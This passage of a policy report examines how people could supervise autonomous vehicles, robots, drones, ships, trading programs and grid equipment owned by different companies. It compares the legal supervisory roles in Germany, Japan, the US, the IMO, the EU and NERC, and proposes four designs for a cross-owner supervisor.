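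International rules for preventing collisions apply to both yachts and uncrewed vessels, and the participants expected operators to know them thoroughly. But the crew off Dominica could not tell from the rules whether a particular yacht's skipper would understand the vessel's behaviour. Lynch recommends training for such encounters, access to local information such as lists of ships due in port, and handover notes that record earlier faults. Someone supervising interactions between different owners' systems would need similar notes about how other companies' systems had behaved.

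### Work outside the job description

The robotaxi companies' letters to Senator Markey described training mainly in terms of the types of request a car makes, but interviews with remote drivers suggest that much of the work falls outside these categories. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 remote drivers at five companies and interviewed four drivers. One driver said a separate telephone line is useful because it lets the driver talk to passengers or the police when the data connection fails. Drivers also relied on local knowledge of difficult junctions, busy crossings and places with poor signal.

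Some of the remote drivers' difficulties came from misunderstandings. A pedestrian mistook one remotely driven car for a driverless one and jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop. The car stopped. Drivers worried that other people might think nobody was in control. They also wanted companies to share training methods, but the companies did not. Remote drivers drive continuously rather than supervise, so supervisors may not experience the same stress and fatigue, but they would encounter the same confused pedestrians and police officers.

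Delivery robots in Seoul depend on people besides those their owners employ. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent over 120 hours in two districts, walking beside robots and interviewing their operators, staff at 15 businesses and more than 30 people who shared the pavement with the robots. The operators, in ordinary clothes, followed the robots and adjusted their routes and speed. They hid in nearby buildings while customers collected orders and came out only if a customer had trouble. Shop staff loaded the robots, watched a separate app, split large orders between several robots and phoned when one was late.

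Street workers adjusted to the robots without instructions. A cargo driver, who knew that two robots came together at lunchtime, moved a cart aside for them. A building's facility manager noticed that a young man walking behind a robot meant a test day. People like these may know more than either company about how two companies' robots get in each other's way, but a supervisor would have to find them and ask.

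Planners can easily overlook this support. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) points out that studies of hospital robots rarely treat the time staff spend helping them as a limited resource. For the delivery robots that work alone for two minutes between 30-second visits, the fan-out of five assumes that the supervisor does nothing but make these visits. If every third visit also requires a three-minute telephone call, the average visit takes 90 seconds and fan-out falls to 120/90 + 1, or about 2.3. Planners who left out the calls would assign the supervisor about twice as many robots as one person can handle.

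The amount of such work probably has to be measured at each site. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns that results from one hospital do not transfer to another unless workflow and resources are comparable. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* uses interviews with 13 local safety experts at Birmingham's National Exhibition Centre to catalogue situations where a remote operator may have to step in for an automated car.

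*Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes a fictional hospital engineer, based on one author's expertise, who combines these tasks. The engineer sets up and repairs robots, calls their vendors when a repair is too difficult, and deals with the concerns of patients and staff. This job resembles looking after robots from several makers, but a fictional scenario cannot show how often a vendor answers or whether two vendors would cooperate.

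Some of the coordination has to happen long before a supervisor's shift. *It Takes a Village* (Jayanti and Avin, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 experts, held as part of a mock parliamentary inquiry into an imaginary case in which a British autonomous weapon killed a civilian. It traces accountability to decisions about design, testing, purchase, training and the handover between operators, as well as the final decision to fire. One task it lists is documenting a system's known limits and passing them on. When systems belong to different owners, somebody would have to do this across companies, and the people who know a robot's limits may have commercial reasons not to share them.

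### What people expect of a machine

Supervisors also have to predict how the people around the machines will behave, and those people's expectations may differ between countries. The largest survey on the subject is the Moral Machine, a website that asked people what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and Kim, 2018) reports 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. The countries fell into three broad clusters, and the differences correlated with institutions and cultural traits.

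*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, gives a typical question in which a car's brakes have failed. The car can continue and kill a woman, a boy and a girl on a crossing, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, who are a woman and two elderly people.

The published country scores are easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for sparing the larger group of 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0 for Japan. These come from the formula

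score = (country's preference − weakest preference) ÷ (strongest preference − weakest preference).

A score of 0 therefore means the weakest preference of any ranked country, which could still be a strong one, and the scores alone do not show how much Japan and the United States differ. Suppose people in the country with the weakest preference spared the larger group 40 percentage points more often than the smaller one, and people in the country with the strongest did so 60 points more often. Japan's figure would then be 40 points and the American figure about 54.

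Critics also question what the answers mean. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) notes that many people choose a neutral option when similar dilemmas offer one, so a forced choice may exaggerate their preferences. *What should AI see?* (2022) objects to using the results as a guide to conduct, because following regional opinion can lead to moral relativism and following the majority can harm vulnerable minorities. The participants were also volunteers who came to a website, so they may not represent their countries. The main problem for a supervisor is that a preference about whom a car should kill is poor evidence about who should wait when delivery robots deadlock.

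Experiments with money bear more directly on whether people give way. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two cars that meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. Both get through easily if both slow down, but each driver gains by pushing on while the other slows. The study compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played one of two games once, with either a human or an AI agent.

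In the *Trust game*, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then cooperate, which gives both 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate, and each can gain by exploiting a partner who does. The AI agent cooperated as often as human players had in the same role. The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated.

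| Decision | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust game, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The clearest difference was among second players who already knew that an AI agent had trusted them. Their odds of returning the favour were 2.5 times as high in Japan as in the United States (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 4.9). On average, an AI agent scores more by trusting people than by stopping at once only if they return the favour more than 43 per cent of the time (30/70). An agent that always trusted people would have averaged 39 points in Japan and 24 in the United States, compared with 30 for stopping at once. By analogy, a robot that always gives way first might do well in one place and badly in another.

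People in Japan who had exploited an AI agent also felt guiltier than those in the United States, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. This could explain the difference in behaviour, but the evidence is only a correlation.

The study does not establish that exploitation is absent in Japan. Across both games combined, Japanese participants cooperated somewhat less with AI agents than with humans, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. The difference between the countries was also not statistically significant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. No human benefited from the AI agents' points, whereas a late delivery robot inconveniences a customer.

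In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated 52 per cent of the time with humans and 49 per cent with AI agents, a difference that was not significant. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation, and that the effect depends on the setting.

### Differences within a country

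Nationality predicts an individual's behaviour poorly, even where the gap between countries is largest. Suppose an AI agent trusts equal numbers of Japanese and American second players. A supervisor who guesses that everyone will exploit the agent is right 55 per cent of the time, and one who guesses that the Japanese will cooperate and the Americans will not is right 61 per cent of the time. Two people picked at random make different choices 52 per cent of the time if they come from different countries, 49 per cent if both are Japanese and 45 per cent if both are American.

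Whether the partner is an AI agent or a human can affect cooperation more than the player's country does. Among American second players, cooperation was 41 percentage points lower with an AI agent than with a human, while the gap between Japan and the United States with an AI partner was 22 points. Karpus and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 1,506 studies that found little variation across 70 societies in how readily people cooperate with other people. They use "culture" to mean only country of residence and acknowledge that language, economics or politics could explain their results.

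Pedestrians in Seoul behaved differently around robots depending on the district. In the business district, people looking at their phones met robots at knee height, stopped abruptly and nearly collided with them. In the residential district, people were more likely to approach the robots, touch them or block them for fun. Behaviour also varied with the time of day. An office worker who ignored a robot in the lunchtime rush might pat it on the way back.

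The robots honked at people or asked them to move, but silently went around dogs, signs and other robots. People in both districts usually stepped aside. Cheon and Shin call the resulting expectation that people will yield *robot privilege*. This expectation is partly a product of design, so a supervisor can't explain pedestrians' behaviour by Korean manners alone. Another company's robot with a different signal, or none, might get a different response on the same pavement.

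A supervisor's job description would therefore be more useful if it required familiarity with the particular streets, their busy hours, the people who work there and the signals that each company's machines give, rather than knowledge of "Japanese norms" or "American norms". National differences can still suggest what to check first when a fleet moves to a new country.

### What people's own accounts can establish

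Interviews are good at revealing tasks that nobody wrote down, but small samples miss rare ones. If one supervisor in ten performs a task, a random group of 17 has an 83 per cent chance of including at least one who does (1 − 0.9¹⁷). Hardin and colleagues interviewed four remote drivers, and a random group of that size would have a 34 per cent chance. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of how common something is. In the same study, 11 of 16 drivers found remote driving more stressful than driving in the vehicle. Even if those 16 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 86 per cent.

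None of these samples was random. Developers at other companies were reluctant to talk to Microsoft's researchers, and some remote drivers hesitated to criticise their industry despite a promise of anonymity. Drivers who said that they never felt disengaged from the road may have been right, but they may also have said so to protect their jobs.

People also cannot report what they failed to notice. A developer who skims an agent's code, for example, cannot describe the errors they missed. The Watchkeeper crew believed that their drone had landed, and only the aircraft's data could show that it had not. Direct observation helps with some of these gaps, as when Cheon and Shin saw operators photographing the robots' mileage screens after deliveries. To find out whether a supervisor's telephone calls clear jams, researchers would have to match the times of the calls with the movement records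 of both owners' machines.

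## Laws and standards that already define supervisory roles

Some of the tasks that supervisors described in interviews, such as reassuring passengers and keeping emergency telephone lines open, are already legal duties in some industries. To write these laws, lawmakers had to decide who must watch an autonomous system, what that person must know and what they may do to it. The laws are good evidence of what lawmakers thought a supervisor needed, but weak evidence of how well supervisors do the job.

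In five of the six roles compared here, the supervisor has power over only one organisation's systems. In the sixth, a *reliability coordinator* in the North American electricity grid gives binding orders to many companies.

### Driverless vehicles in Germany and Japan

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 28 July 2021. *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a newsletter from the law firm Luther, explains that such a vehicle needs no driver, but a natural person must exercise *technical supervision* and be able to intervene in an emergency. The Road Traffic Act defines the technical supervisor as the person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve a manoeuvre that it may not carry out by itself.

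Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and a driverless shuttle could pass only by crossing a solid white line. The shuttle stops, proposes crossing the line and sends the supervisor data for judging the proposal. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are sufficient to judge it and it would not endanger traffic. The shuttle then checks the order, and must stop safely instead if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. The supervisor cannot override this check, but can order the shuttle to stop at any time.

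If the vehicle cannot continue its trip, it enters a *minimal-risk condition*. A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, recommended wording in 2021 under which the vehicle stops in the safest possible place, either automatically or at the supervisor's command. The supervisor must then contact the passengers immediately and take steps to protect other traffic. Those steps could include phoning a rival company whose car is stuck behind the shuttle, but the supervisor has no power over that car.

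Germany's autonomous driving law mainly holds the vehicle's *keeper* responsible, roughly what this report calls the owner, according to Kleemann and Arzt (2021) in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*. They add that a private person could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. The keeper must ensure that somebody performs the technical supervision. An accompanying regulation, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, sets further requirements for the manufacturer, the keeper and the supervisor. The supervisor, for example, needs a technical qualification and a driving licence. The industry association Bitkom wants lighter duties. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), it calls a full inspection every 90 days disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves. Self-diagnosis can detect a worn brake, but it probably can't detect that a vehicle's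 way of yielding works badly with another company's cars.

Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed *specified automated operation*, driving without a driver under set conditions, since April 2023. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who may ride in the vehicle or monitor it remotely. A remote supervisor needs clear video and sound from the vehicle. If the monitoring equipment fails, the supervisor must end the automated operation immediately. After an accident, the supervisor must notify the emergency services and send someone to the scene.

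The Japanese supervisor's job is thus closer to arranging help than to advising the software about lanes. In Germany, by contrast, a stationary vehicle can wait for its supervisor to approve a manoeuvre. The Japanese commission must also hear the opinion of the local mayor, who knows the streets, before it grants a permit. The mayor has no part in supervising the vehicles afterwards.

### Drones, ships and trading programs

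The United States is close to creating two roles for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025) proposed them in a rule known as Part 108. It sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*) but did not make the contents public. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The details below come from the 2025 proposal and may have changed.

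An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the overall safety and security of a company's flights. *Flight coordinators* would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither would need a pilot's certificate, but both would undergo security checks. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) states that the operating company would bear the main responsibility. It also lists a limit of 100 active drones for a company that delivers packages under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation.

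The FAA's proposal has no fixed ratio of drones to coordinators. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises the requirement as no more drones than a coordinator can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer would state a ratio in its manual, and the FAA would assess plans to fly several drones at once case by case. If the manual allowed 20 drones per coordinator, a company flying 100 drones would need five coordinators on duty. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* gives the proposed work limit as 50 hours a week, so keeping five coordinators on duty day and night would take at least 17 people (5 × 168/50 = 16.8).

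Coordinators would also need five hours of supervised experience on each make and model of drone, and another five hours on it every 12 months to stay current. Someone who covered one model from each of six companies would need 30 hours at first and 30 hours a year after that. This is a modest burden, but it builds familiarity only with each model separately, because the hours need not include any encounters between drones of different makes.

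Software would handle most conflicts between companies. Each operator would declare a flight's *operational intent*, a block of airspace with a start and an end time. An *automated data service provider*, either an approved company or the operator itself, would compare the declarations and find overlaps in advance. During the flight, another function would check whether each drone was following its declared plan. These checks could prevent many encounters that a human would be too slow to resolve. But a coordinator whose drone met a stray one would still command only their own drone. Ryan also cites a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, on gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

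The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has kept the traditional idea of a master. Its working group on autonomous ships agreed in 2023 that each ship should have a human master who can intervene when necessary but need not be on board. A *remote operator* may run some of a ship's functions from a centre on shore. One master might be responsible for several ships under certain conditions, but each ship should have only one master at a time. The working group did not settle who could command two ships of different owners. Under its 2025 timetable, IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

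Financial regulators have gone further in requiring contact between organisations. The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, have applied since January 2018. Whenever a firm's programs send orders, both the trader in charge and an independent risk controller must monitor them in real time, and the controller must not be the trader's subordinate. The controller's independence helps with what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, since a trader who profits from a program has a reason to let it run.

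The firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of an event. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 in that time, so the rules also require automatic limits on orders before they leave the firm and a way to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its lines of contact periodically. A similar test might have found the fault in SpaceX's paging system before ESA needed an answer about Aeolus.

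### The six roles compared

The table gives the main provisions for each role, using the 2025 proposal for drones and the IMO working group's principles for ships.

| | Technical supervisor (Germany) | Supervisor of specified automated operation (Japan) | Operations supervisor and flight coordinator (US) | Remote master and operator (IMO) | Monitoring staff (EU trading) | Reliability coordinator (North America) |
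|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is supervised | Driverless vehicles in an approved area | Driverless vehicles under a local permit | Drones beyond the operator's sight | Ships controlled partly or wholly by software or from shore | Programs of one firm and its clients | A region's high-voltage grid |
| Powers | Release manoeuvres, deactivate | End the operation, send help | Intervene in flights | Command the ship | Correct or withdraw trading | Give binding orders to many companies |
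| Information owed | Proposed manoeuvres, data for judging them, fault signals | Video and sound from the vehicle | Whether a drone is keeping to its plan | Enough to keep watch from shore | Real-time alerts | Whatever data the coordinator specifies |
| Qualifications | Technical qualification, driving licence | Training by the company | Training, five hours per model, security check | Seafarers' qualifications, adapted to remote work | Suitable skills, independent risk control | Certificate, regular training |
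| Numbers or response times | No fixed ratio, must act without delay | No fixed ratio, must act immediately | As many drones as a coordinator can safely manage | One master per ship at a time | Alerts within five seconds | New assessment every 30 minutes |
| Permitted location | Not fixed by the Act's definition | In the vehicle or at a remote monitoring site | Company's main base must be in the US | On board or at a shore centre, with duties across borders unsettled | Not fixed, must be reachable | Control centre with a backup |
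| Liability | Keeper, even without fault; supervisor for own fault | Mainly whoever operates the vehicle | Mainly the company | Mainly the shipowner | Firm answers to its regulator | Organisation faces fines |
| Reaches beyond one owner | No | No | No, but data services compare companies' plans | No | Partly, through clients and contact duties | Yes |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since 2021 | In force since 2023 | Final rule under review | Voluntary code before a mandatory one | In force since 2018 | Mandatory in the US since 2007 |

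None of the rules for vehicles and drones specifies how many machines one person may supervise. This is partly sensible, because the number a person can manage depends on the task, but it leaves companies to decide what is safe, probably based only on experience with their own fleets. Similarly, the liability rules usually identify who must pay when one system causes harm, but give nobody the task of preventing a harmful pattern that several systems contribute to.

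### The reliability coordinator

Power lines and generators with different owners affect each other within seconds, because electricity takes every available path, not just the one named in a contract. Each owner's view of its own equipment is therefore insufficient. Suppose two lines carry 1,000 megawatts to a city, 500 on each. The northern company's line can carry 700 megawatts and the southern company's line 600, so both companies see spare capacity. But if the northern line fails and there is no other route, all 1,000 megawatts shift to the southern line, 400 more than it can carry. That line would then disconnect too, and the city would lose its supply.

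The two lines together must carry no more than 600 megawatts if the grid is to survive the loss of either one. A coordinator who sees both can order a power station outside the city to produce 400 megawatts less and one inside it to produce 400 more. Both lines are free of faults, and neither company could have found the danger from its own readings.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for this work. It defines the reliability coordinator as the highest authority for the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid, with a view wide enough to calculate limits that individual companies cannot see. More than a dozen organisations hold the role, each for its own area. Their work follows a cycle:

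1. The coordinator specifies the data it needs, and the companies in its area must supply them. The specification covers what to send and how often.
2. It studies the next day's plans, including lines and power stations that will be out of service.
3. During the day, it ensures that somebody assesses the actual state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a line or generator failed.
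4. If it finds a danger, it acts directly or issues an *operating instruction*, such as an order to reduce a power station's output.
5. On the telephone, the recipient repeats the instruction and the coordinator confirms it or corrects it.
6. The recipient must obey unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A company that cannot obey must tell the coordinator.

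Exceeding some limits could cause a blackout to spread. When one of these limits is exceeded, the coordinator must act, or direct others to act, within a set period, which NERC caps at 30 minutes.

The company's staff operate most of the equipment and carry out the coordinator's order, so they can stop the order if, for example, a repair crew is working on the line. The coordinator has authority over the joint result, while the company keeps the detailed knowledge of its equipment. This arrangement also clearly addresses the danger Leveson and Thomas describe, in which two controllers command the same machine without a way to resolve their differences.

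Two coordinators can still disagree across a boundary. If they have calculated different values for a critical limit on the same equipment, both must use the more restrictive one. If they disagree about whether an emergency exists, they must act as though it does. These grid rules settle in advance how to act when coordinators disagree, though they lead to some unnecessary interventions. Over Überlingen, by contrast, the crews had two conflicting instructions and the rules set no clear priority between them.

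A coordinator's order can also protect one company's customers at another company's expense. An earlier version of NERC's standard expressly required coordinators to put the reliability of the whole area before any other entity's interests. Control-room operators need a NERC certificate, and coordinators must have a backup means of communication and test it every month. US regulators can fine an organisation more than $1 million a day for a serious violation.

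Much of this authority followed the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Reliability coordinators already existed, but compliance with the reliability rules was voluntary. One coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), lacked some of the real-time data it needed, and its main analysis tool was out of action for part of the afternoon. It also had no adequate joint procedure with the neighbouring coordinator for handling trouble near their boundary. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and they took effect in 2007.

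Mandatory standards did not prevent a large blackout in September 2011. A line failed in Arizona, and within 11 minutes the disturbance had spread across parts of Arizona, southern California and Mexico, cutting off power to about 2.7 million customers. Federal investigators found that both planning and awareness of neighbouring networks had been inadequate. An assessment every 30 minutes helps only if people use it to identify the danger before the first line fails, because they have little time to react afterwards.

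The role shows that a person can direct several owners' equipment under clear rules, but robots are harder to supervise in this way. Engineers can calculate fairly accurately how power will shift when a line fails, while a coordinator of delivery robots would have to predict the behaviour of software that competitors keep secret and update often. Grid companies must also register and supply their data, whereas a new robot company may start operating on the pavement without doing either.

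### What the EU's AI rules add

The EU AI Act sets general duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, rather than creating a job for one industry. Under Article 14, a *provider*, roughly the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too readily, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, a *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

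These duties correspond well to what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective supervisor. Competence and information provide epistemic access, and authority and a working stop function provide causal power. But a deployer can give its staff authority only over systems it controls. For example, Article 26 does not let a hospital employee who is authorised to stop the hospital's robot also stop a supplier's robot.

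The duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by Annex I, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies more time to finish the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance.

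Even then, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to most driverless cars, aircraft and ships, because the Act leaves these mainly to the laws of their own sectors. Annex III, however, includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or electricity supply. A city's AI system for directing traffic could therefore fall under Article 14 while the robotaxis it directs do not, and someone supervising both would have to work under two sets of rules.

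Standards bodies are preparing two documents on oversight. The European one is EN 18229-3. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft of it for comment on 30 July 2026 as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The scope of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers both requirements and guidance, and the document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These may not include the operator of a port where several companies' machines meet.

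The international document is ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which applies to all types of organisation and covers a system's whole life. National standards bodies began voting on the draft on 24 November 2025. Because it is guidance, following it will not by itself establish compliance with the AI Act. Like the 2020 ergonomics report on RIA systems, it can inform a job description but cannot give anybody authority.

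### Why general oversight rules fit groups of systems poorly

Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that both Article 14 and the ISO/IEC draft assume a bounded system that presents its results to a person. Software agents often work differently. For example, a hospital's agent might order a medicine from a supplier's agent, which then chooses a courier company's agent to arrange transport. The pharmacist would see one result, "arrives at 4 pm", and could accept or reject it. No human at the hospital would see how the courier's agent made room for the delivery, perhaps by postponing a delivery to another hospital.

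An organisation that assesses its system's impact is supposed to identify the people it could affect, directly or indirectly. To include the other hospital's patients, the first hospital would have to know whom the courier's agent affects, and that agent might use further agents. Nannini and colleagues found no method for combining such assessments along a chain of providers, so each company could assess its own system carefully without anybody considering the postponed delivery.

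Contracts do not necessarily solve this. The Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and certain suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider can only make such agreements with suppliers it knows, so there may be none covering a service that an agent finds while running. Providers must also, where relevant, analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems after release, but they have no power to make companies with which they have no agreement cooperate, so they lack the means to close the joint evaluation gap.

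Testing every possible sequence of actions beforehand is impractical because the number of sequences grows too fast. An agent that can choose among ten tools at each of five steps has 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences. Two such agents that affect each other have 10 billion combinations, even without counting differences in timing. Testers would therefore have to select dangerous states or interactions to test.

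The paper also reports the legal scholar Fink's concern that a human overseer under Article 14 can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. A cross-owner supervisor would be particularly exposed to this, because a company might reasonably hope that appointing one person to watch everybody's systems would also shift some of the blame to that person.

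Nannini and colleagues suggest that when a person has to approve one action, only the steps that depend on it should wait. While the pharmacist reviews a payment, for example, the hospital's agent could continue to compare delivery times. After approval, the software would check the held steps again because the situation may have changed. This could reduce the pressure to approve things quickly, but the software must identify which steps depend on which. That is hard when half of them take place in another company's system.

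The paper is a legal analysis, not a test of supervisors. Most of the European draft standards were confidential when it appeared in April 2026, so Nannini and colleagues inferred from the Act what the standards would need to contain. They wrote before the EU adopted the Omnibus and before the separate draft on human oversight appeared in July. Their main objection still holds for the duties in the Act, because a better standard for one provider cannot create authority over another. However, Article 14 is flexible, and they leave open whether it could allow supervision through later audits or monitoring of a whole process, which would suit a group of systems better than approval of each result.

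Their examples also concern agents that delegate work, where at least some of the companies have agreed to deal with each other. When two robots meet by chance, the companies behind them may have no such relationship and normally have no contract.

### A blockage under three countries' laws

Suppose a company runs a driverless shuttle in Aachen, a German city near the Dutch border, and employs its supervisor in Manila. This arrangement is realistic, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines already advise cars in another country. The supervisor releases a manoeuvre around a parked lorry, and the shuttle stops nose to nose with a driverless delivery van, which has a Dutch licence and its own supervisor in Rotterdam. Each vehicle waits for the other to reverse.

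The van's Dutch licence does not by itself entitle it to drive in Aachen without a driver. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic allows an automated driving system to take the place of a driver if the system complies with national law, but limits the effect to the territory where that law applies. The van's owner therefore needs permission under German law. Assume that both vehicles have it. The people involved could then give the following orders:

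- The supervisor in Manila may release another manoeuvre for the shuttle or deactivate it. This person may ask the van's supervisor to move the van but cannot order it.
- The supervisor in Rotterdam has corresponding powers over the van and none over the shuttle.
- A German police officer at the scene may direct both vehicles, and the officer's instructions take precedence over the ordinary traffic rules. If the vehicles do not respond, the police can have them removed.
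- The German vehicle authority may later restrict or withdraw its approval of a vehicle that proves unsafe. The Dutch authority may act on the van's Dutch licence but cannot direct traffic in Aachen.
- Philippine authorities can enforce rules on working hours and workplace safety in Manila. They have no authority over the street.

The police officer is thus the only person with authority over both vehicles, but knows the least about their software and cannot compel a person in Manila to act. In practice, the officer would call the shuttle company's emergency number, and the outcome would depend largely on whether somebody answered.

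It is less clear whether the supervisor may work from Manila. The Road Traffic Act's definition does not mention a location, but the supervisor must meet the German requirements for the role, and the authorities would have to accept foreign qualifications. The company must also meet EU rules on exporting personal data before it sends video of people in Aachen to the Philippines. Restricting this video could protect pedestrians' privacy but deprive the supervisor of information needed to keep them safe.

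Suppose a cyclist swerves to avoid the two vehicles, falls and breaks an arm. German law would normally govern the claim under the EU's Rome II Regulation, because the injury occurred in Germany. The cyclist could claim against a vehicle's keeper without proving that the keeper or supervisor was at fault. If both keepers were liable, they would divide the cost according to how much each vehicle contributed to the accident. If the damages were €20,000 and the court attributed 70 per cent to the shuttle, its keeper would pay €14,000 and the van's keeper €6,000. The court would need both companies' records to determine these shares.

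A claim against the supervisor personally is harder. Rome II requires a court to take account of the safety rules in force where the event giving rise to the liability took place. That event could be the supervisor's decision in Manila or the shuttle's movement in Aachen. Lawmakers wrote the regulation in 2007 without remote supervisors in mind, and courts have not yet settled which event counts. German rules seem the natural choice for judging a manoeuvre on a German street, but a Philippine limit on working hours might also matter if the supervisor was exhausted.

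If nobody is hurt and the van only arrives an hour late, its owner may recover nothing, because the keeper's strict liability covers injury and damage to property, and German courts rarely treat a short blockage as damage to the blocked vehicle. The most common harm that two fleets cause each other could therefore go uncompensated. A regulator or an agreement between the companies would then have to create the incentive to prevent it.

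An agreement can also give a supervisor authority in another country. MISO, an American organisation, acts as reliability coordinator for the Canadian province of Manitoba, whose utility agreed to this in advance. The companies in Aachen could similarly authorise one supervisor to order either vehicle to reverse, if that person met the German requirements for both. They would still have to decide who pays if the order is wrong.

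## Proposed roles for supervising several owners' systems together

The two companies in Aachen could agree in advance that one person may move either vehicle. That person could work for one company, for both or for the city, or could take charge only after a program has stopped the vehicles. These options give four designs for a cross-owner supervisor.

| Design | Who appoints the person | Whose systems the person can stop | Where it fits best |
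|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison supervisor | Each owner | The employer's own | Slow encounters between a few owners |
| Coordinator under a shared agreement | The owners jointly, or the site operator | Those of every owner that signed | Hospitals, ports and warehouses |
| Public officer for a place | A city or other public authority | All those in the area | Public streets |
| Automatic monitors with an incident commander | Whoever runs the shared platform | All those connected to the monitors | Markets and other fast systems |

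None of these jobs seems to have a complete published description. All four designs are this report's own, and each extends an existing practice or a published proposal.

### The four designs and their precedents

A liaison supervisor oversees one owner's systems and must also warn and respond to the other owners' liaisons. The nearest existing practice is in EU trading, where regulators and exchanges must be able to reach a firm's monitoring staff at all times. This design needs no new authority, and it would have suited ESA and SpaceX, which had days to discuss the risk of a collision between Aeolus and Starlink 44. However, the number of links between liaisons grows quickly, from three with three owners to 45 with ten. Each liaison also works for an owner that would prefer the other owner's system to give way.

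With a shared coordinator, ten owners need only ten lines of communication, one between each owner and the coordinator. The closest example is in Singapore, where public hospitals use software called RoMi-H to connect robots from different makers with each other and with lifts, doors and alarms. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)*, a specification for suppliers, provides for a system integrator at each hospital. Suppliers must give the integrator the information needed to check the software, and the integrator receives an alert when a connection fails. The integrator mainly connects and tests equipment, and the specification has no clause on watching the robots during a shift. A shared coordinator would also watch the robots as they work, with authority like that of a reliability coordinator in the electricity grid, but only over owners that had signed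 the agreement.

A public officer for a street or district would have authority over every autonomous system there, whoever owned it. Some California officials can already order all driverless cars out of a zone, but only in emergencies. A permanent officer could also match different companies' stoppage records and set local rules, such as which vehicle reverses on a narrow street. Simon Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, argued that regulators of autonomous systems need to bring all the interested parties together, know what to ask about a system's grasp of its surroundings, and be able to challenge the answers. Few traffic officers have training in this kind of questioning.

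An officer whose authority covers only one place does not require states to cede authority to a supervisor abroad, which they may be unwilling to do. An officer in Aachen, for example, would not reduce any power the Netherlands or the Philippines had over German streets. The legal evidence for such local authority is good, because police powers and California's zones already work this way. There is little evidence of results, since California's rule is new. Local authority does not help with satellites or software agents, which may affect several countries at once.

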